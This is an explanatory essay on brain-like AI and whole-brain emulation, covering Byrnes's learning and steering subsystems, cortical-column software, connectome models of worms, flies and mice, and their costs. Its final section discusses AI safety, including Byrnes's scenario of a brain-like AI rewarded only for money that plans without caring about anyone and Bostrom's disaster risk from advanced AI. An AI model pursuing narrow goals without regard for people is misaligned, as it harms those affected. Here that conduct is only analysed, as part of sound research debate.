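Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks designers need to copy much less of the layout. In a 2022 series of posts on brain-like AGI, he divided the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem makes up about 96% of the human brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. He thinks this subsystem starts life with learning algorithms but no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains drives and reactions that evolution specified in detail. It sends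 the learning subsystem signals about what is good or bad.

For example, evolution could prepare a toddler for sugar, and her steering subsystem rewards her for tasting something sweet. Her learning subsystem has to work out that the biscuits are in the blue tin, because evolution could not prepare her for that.

If Byrnes is right, an engineer who wants a brain-like AGI needs a learning algorithm and a set of drives, and can ignore the trillions of connections that an adult has learned. The algorithm and drives could both be short enough to fit in a genome. This view conflicts with Zador's emphasis on inherited wiring rules. Byrnes accepts that animals have many innate abilities but attributes most of them to the steering subsystem, so a foal that walks within hours of birth doesn't settle the disagreement. It would help to know how much of the cortex's detailed wiring is useful before an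 animal has any experience. Byrnes hasn't built a system of this kind, and nobody has worked out the cortex's learning algorithm in enough detail to program it.

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, makes a related argument about cost functions, the measures of error that training tries to reduce. In 2016 he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain uses many cost functions, which differ between regions and change as a child develops. In a December 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he drew on Byrnes's division and suggested that AI researchers have neglected cost functions. Developers first train a language model on one simple cost function, its error in predicting the next token. Evolution may have encoded much of the brain's information about how to learn in more elaborate cost functions.

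This might help explain why language models need so much more text than children do. One could test the idea by training identical networks on the same data, some with the brain's cost functions and some with the usual ones. But neuroscientists would first have to find out what the brain's cost functions are.

### Copying the cortical column

The Thousand Brains Project copies a smaller unit, the cortical column, which is a narrow vertical section of the neocortex. The project grew out of the work of Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta and thinks that each column learns its own models of whole objects. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes software in which each "learning module" represents one column and shares its inferences with the others in a common format.

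Monty, the first such system, recognises objects by moving a sensor over them. It might record that a mug has a curved surface in one place and a handle in another. To identify an object, it senses one location after another and rules out the known objects that don't match. When it learns, it changes only its record of the location it is sensing, whereas backpropagation calculates changes to weights throughout a network.

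According to *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Monty learns with far less computation than deep networks and also compares well with them when it uses what it has learned. The researchers tested it on recognising 77 simulated household objects and identifying their orientation. They designed Monty with learning without labels in mind, but left that for later work. The results are good evidence that this approach suits the task, but recognising objects is very different from planning or conversation.

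Monty is weaker evidence about brains because it copies a theory of what cortical columns do. Neuroscientists disagree about whether columns have a specific function. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams described the column as a structure without a function.

### How whole-brain emulation would work

Whole-brain emulation means running a particular brain on a computer by copying its cells and connections in enough detail to reproduce what it does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from simulation, much as Rapaport does. A simulation, such as a language model trained on a woman's diary, could imitate her style. If someone asked it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would either retrieve the memory or report that she had forgotten it.

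Emulating a brain takes four steps:

1. Recording: while the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons. They also switch particular neurons on and off to see what changes.
2. Mapping: after the animal dies, they cut its brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph them under a microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.
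3. Modelling: they choose equations for the neurons and synapses, and use the recordings to estimate values that the map doesn't show, such as how strongly one neuron affects another.
4. Running: they connect the model to a real or virtual body and compare its activity and behaviour with the animal's.

Mapping brains has advanced much further than recording their activity. Researchers can preserve a dead brain and image it for as long as they need, but a live brain moves, and light doesn't travel far through it. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each one. The closest attempts have covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons.

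### The worm with 302 neurons

John White and colleagues published a connectome of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, after about 15 years of work. They traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens and combined sections from five worms. The worm has only 302 neurons, so a laptop can easily run a model of them, but nobody has reproduced everything the worm does.

The main problem is that the map leaves out much of what determines how the worm behaves:

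- It doesn't show the strength of each connection, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few neurons directly.
- Many of the worm's neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, so standard models of spiking neurons don't fit them.
- Neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to. The worm has genes for more than 300 such signalling molecules. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons, and found that they often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested.
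- Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so data from different worms may not fit together.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the nervous system sends signals to the body and gets no feedback from it. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of 136 of the worm's neurons, includes this feedback and moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. Its developers adjusted the connections between neurons until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so some of its success comes from that adjustment.

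One can also ignore the wiring and train a network to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings. Quilee Simeon and colleagues did this with data from 284 worms and could predict about 20 time steps ahead, each lasting about 0.7 seconds. In their best-scaling model, doubling the data divided the error by 1.57. If the length of a good prediction grows at the same rate, reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, requires a ninefold improvement:

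log 9 / log 1.57 ≈ 4.9 doublings, or about 30 times as much data.

That means recording more than 8,000 worms, and the model would still predict only neural activity, not behaviour.

The failure to emulate the worm suggests that copying a brain may require some understanding of how it works. Researchers had the worm's complete wiring diagram for decades, but they didn't know which other details mattered, and until recently they couldn't measure many of them. The failure doesn't show that emulation is impossible, since no well-funded organisation has ever collected all the necessary data on the worm in one coordinated effort.

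### What a map of the fly's brain can predict

In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome, or wiring map, of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model with remarkably few assumptions. They treated all neurons as identical. Each one adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses its charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. When neuron j fires, it changes the voltage of neuron i by

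w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij,

where n_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, s_j is +1 if neuron j excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the same for every synapse in the brain. For illustration, suppose W is 0.3 millivolts and a neuron fires when it is 7 millivolts above its resting voltage. A neuron with ten synapses onto it adds 3 millivolts per spike, so three spikes in quick succession will make it fire.

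W was the only number the researchers had to fit. They chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons in the model strongly activated a neuron that extends its feeding tube. They then used the model to predict what would happen if they stimulated or silenced other neurons involved in feeding and grooming. Of 164 predictions, 91% matched experiments on real flies. That is less impressive if many of the predictions were that nothing would happen. But with only one adjustable number, the researchers could hardly have forced the model to fit, so most of its success must come from the wiring.

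The model falls far short of an emulation. Its neurons don't fire unless stimulated, it can't learn, and it leaves out most of the brain's chemical signals. Feeding and grooming are also among the fly's best-understood behaviours.

In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of about 45,000 neurons, connected according to the map of the fly's visual system. They used backpropagation to find the missing values, training the model to detect motion in film clips. Particular neurons in the trained model responded to the same directions of motion as their counterparts in real flies. This result depended heavily on the connections being right. In this case, copying the wiring narrowed the search for the missing values, although the goal was to explain a fly's vision rather than to build a better motion detector.

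### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly that it said ran on a copy of a real fly's brain. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quoted the chief executive, Michael Andregg, calling the fly "a real uploaded animal". The company had connected a model of over 125,000 neurons to a body in a physics simulator. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from the work of Shiu and colleagues, and Eon had not released the new connection to the body. Eon said it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

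Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress" and credited other groups' models. Neuroscientists objected that the video proved much less than Andregg had claimed. A fly's brain controls its legs and wings through the ventral nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asked how Eon's brain model could control a body without one.

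Lifelike movement is poor evidence of a copied brain, because a trained controller can produce it too. In Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, a virtual fly walks and flies realistically under the control of an ordinary neural network trained to imitate real flies. *The digital sphinx* paired a digital worm brain with a digital fly body, a deliberately absurd combination that also behaved convincingly after training by trial and error.

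A newer map of a male fly does include the ventral nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons in all. When it attracted public attention in September 2026, hobbyists quickly connected it to video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that the map could run Doom and play Super Mario 64. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations with available code didn't show the connectome turning what the fly sees into movement. The developer of the Beat Saber fly, for example, said it had learned one song and couldn't play others. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or changed the connectome itself by training.

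To help settle such claims, developers could scramble the connections as a control, train the scrambled version in the same way and see whether it plays as well. If it does, the fly's particular wiring contributed nothing. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports brain emulation, has called for agreed definitions and tests of success.

### From a fly to a mouse

Computers can already run very large brain models. In November 2025, a team that included Tadashi Yamazaki and Anton Arkhipov presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It took about 32 seconds to simulate one second. The year before, researchers at Fudan University had simulated 86 billion much simpler neurons, as many as a human brain has, taking 120 seconds for each simulated second.

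But neither team had a connectome to copy. The mouse simulation used general data about cell types and the connections between brain areas. The Fudan team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show individual neurons, and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. These projects show that the computers are nearly good enough, but the models could still behave very differently from real brains.

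The largest piece of mouse brain mapped down to its synapses is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the tracing. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

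Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, now thinks it could take about five years and $100 million. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press, January 2026), he credits three advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size, which makes the connections visible under cheaper light microscopes. They can label neurons with combinations of proteins that appear as different colours. And Google's PATHFINDER software can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tracing an hour.

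His figure works out at about $1.40 per neuron. The 2025 report put the cost at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish, which would make a mouse map cost $7 billion. The new estimate therefore assumes that costs will fall about 70-fold. Checking is the least certain part. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so at PATHFINDER's rate it would take

5 × 10^11 / 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours.

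About 170 copies running day and night could finish the checking in five years. But if each of those hours also required an hour of work from a person paid $20 an hour, this step alone would cost about $150 million, more than Schons's entire budget.

The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. At $1.40 per neuron, a map of the human brain would cost $120 billion. Schons still finds it plausible that people reading his essay will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades.

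### What the Blue Brain Project left unmeasured

An earlier attempt to build a detailed mammalian brain lacked the measurements it needed. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and in 2009 he said that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, which he had proposed. It eventually received about €600 million. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its management and narrow approach. The project replaced its leadership and moved towards building shared databases and computing tools. It ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, and Blue Brain closed in 2024.

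Blue Brain produced a model of part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its researchers had no connectome, so they placed computer-generated neurons at realistic densities, connected those that passed close to one another, and removed connections until their number matched measurements. The model's activity resembled that of living tissue in several tests. But neurons that touch don't always connect, and if the real wiring follows more specific rules, the model misses them. Critics objected to calling the model a reconstruction when so much of it came from assumptions.

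The researchers included as much biological detail as possible so that they wouldn't need a theory of what the cortex does, but where they lacked measurements, they still needed a theory of how it is wired. Future emulations of mammals will have a similar problem if, as Zanichelli and colleagues expect, nobody records every neuron in a mouse brain in the foreseeable future. They recommend studying worms, fish and flies until researchers can reliably infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, and then applying what they learn to maps of larger brains. Emulating a brain this way would require a very good understanding of its cells, but not of how it thinks.

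### Whether brain-like AI would be safer

Some people want to copy brains because they expect the result to be safer than other kinds of AI. One argument is that a machine that works as people do would be more likely to share human motives, and another is that people would understand it better. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues, including Marblestone and Zador, proposed several ways neuroscience could make AI safer, such as training models on recordings of brain activity and identifying the brain's loss functions.

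The argument about motives is strongest for an accurate emulation of a particular person. That person's friends would have some idea of what she cares about and how she behaves under pressure, whereas nobody would know this about a new kind of machine. But people can be cruel, and power often changes them. An emulation would also live in circumstances no person has experienced. Someone could copy it a thousand times, run it faster than a human brain, or edit it.

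In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether to promote brain emulation. He worried that research intended to produce emulations might first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a whole brain. Engineers could build such a system without fully understanding it, and it might not have human motives. He thought it might be less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch.

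He also pointed out that emulations might only postpone the danger, because someone would probably later build a more capable artificial mind. People would then have to survive two transitions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to advanced AI has a 30% chance of ending in disaster, and that the transition to emulations has a 10% chance. The chance of surviving both transitions is 0.9 × (1 − x), where x is the remaining risk from advanced AI. This is better than the 70% chance of surviving the direct route only if x is below about 22%. Emulations would therefore have to make the later transition considerably safer, perhaps by doing safety research very quickly.

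In Byrnes's account, a brain-like AI could lack human motives because compassion, guilt and the wish for approval come from the steering subsystem. A company could copy only the learning subsystem, which provides the intelligence, and reward it for something simple such as making money. The result might learn and plan as people do without caring about anyone. He expects this to happen by default, because companies would most want the learning algorithm and nobody yet knows how the brain produces social instincts.

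He therefore wants researchers to work out how those instincts arise before anyone completes the learning algorithm, so that designers could include them. This would only partly solve the problem, because human social instincts also include envy and spite, and designers would have to decide which instincts to keep. Even with the same instincts, an AI might develop differently from a child because its body and upbringing would be different.

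Whether people would understand a brain-like machine better depends on what its designers copy. Yamakawa's components have names and defined functions, which should make faults easier to trace. But he acknowledges that learning components often behave in ways their designers didn't expect, and that the difficulty grows quickly when several work together. An emulation might have no such labels. Researchers could inspect every part of it, as they can with a language model, but they have been able to inspect the worm's wiring since 1986 and still can't fully explain the worm's behaviour.

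An emulation can't make the first AGI safer if it arrives afterwards. Schons began studying brain emulation mainly because he hoped to reduce the risks from advanced AI by giving AI systems human ways of thinking. He has since become less certain that this would help, because other kinds of AI are developing so quickly.
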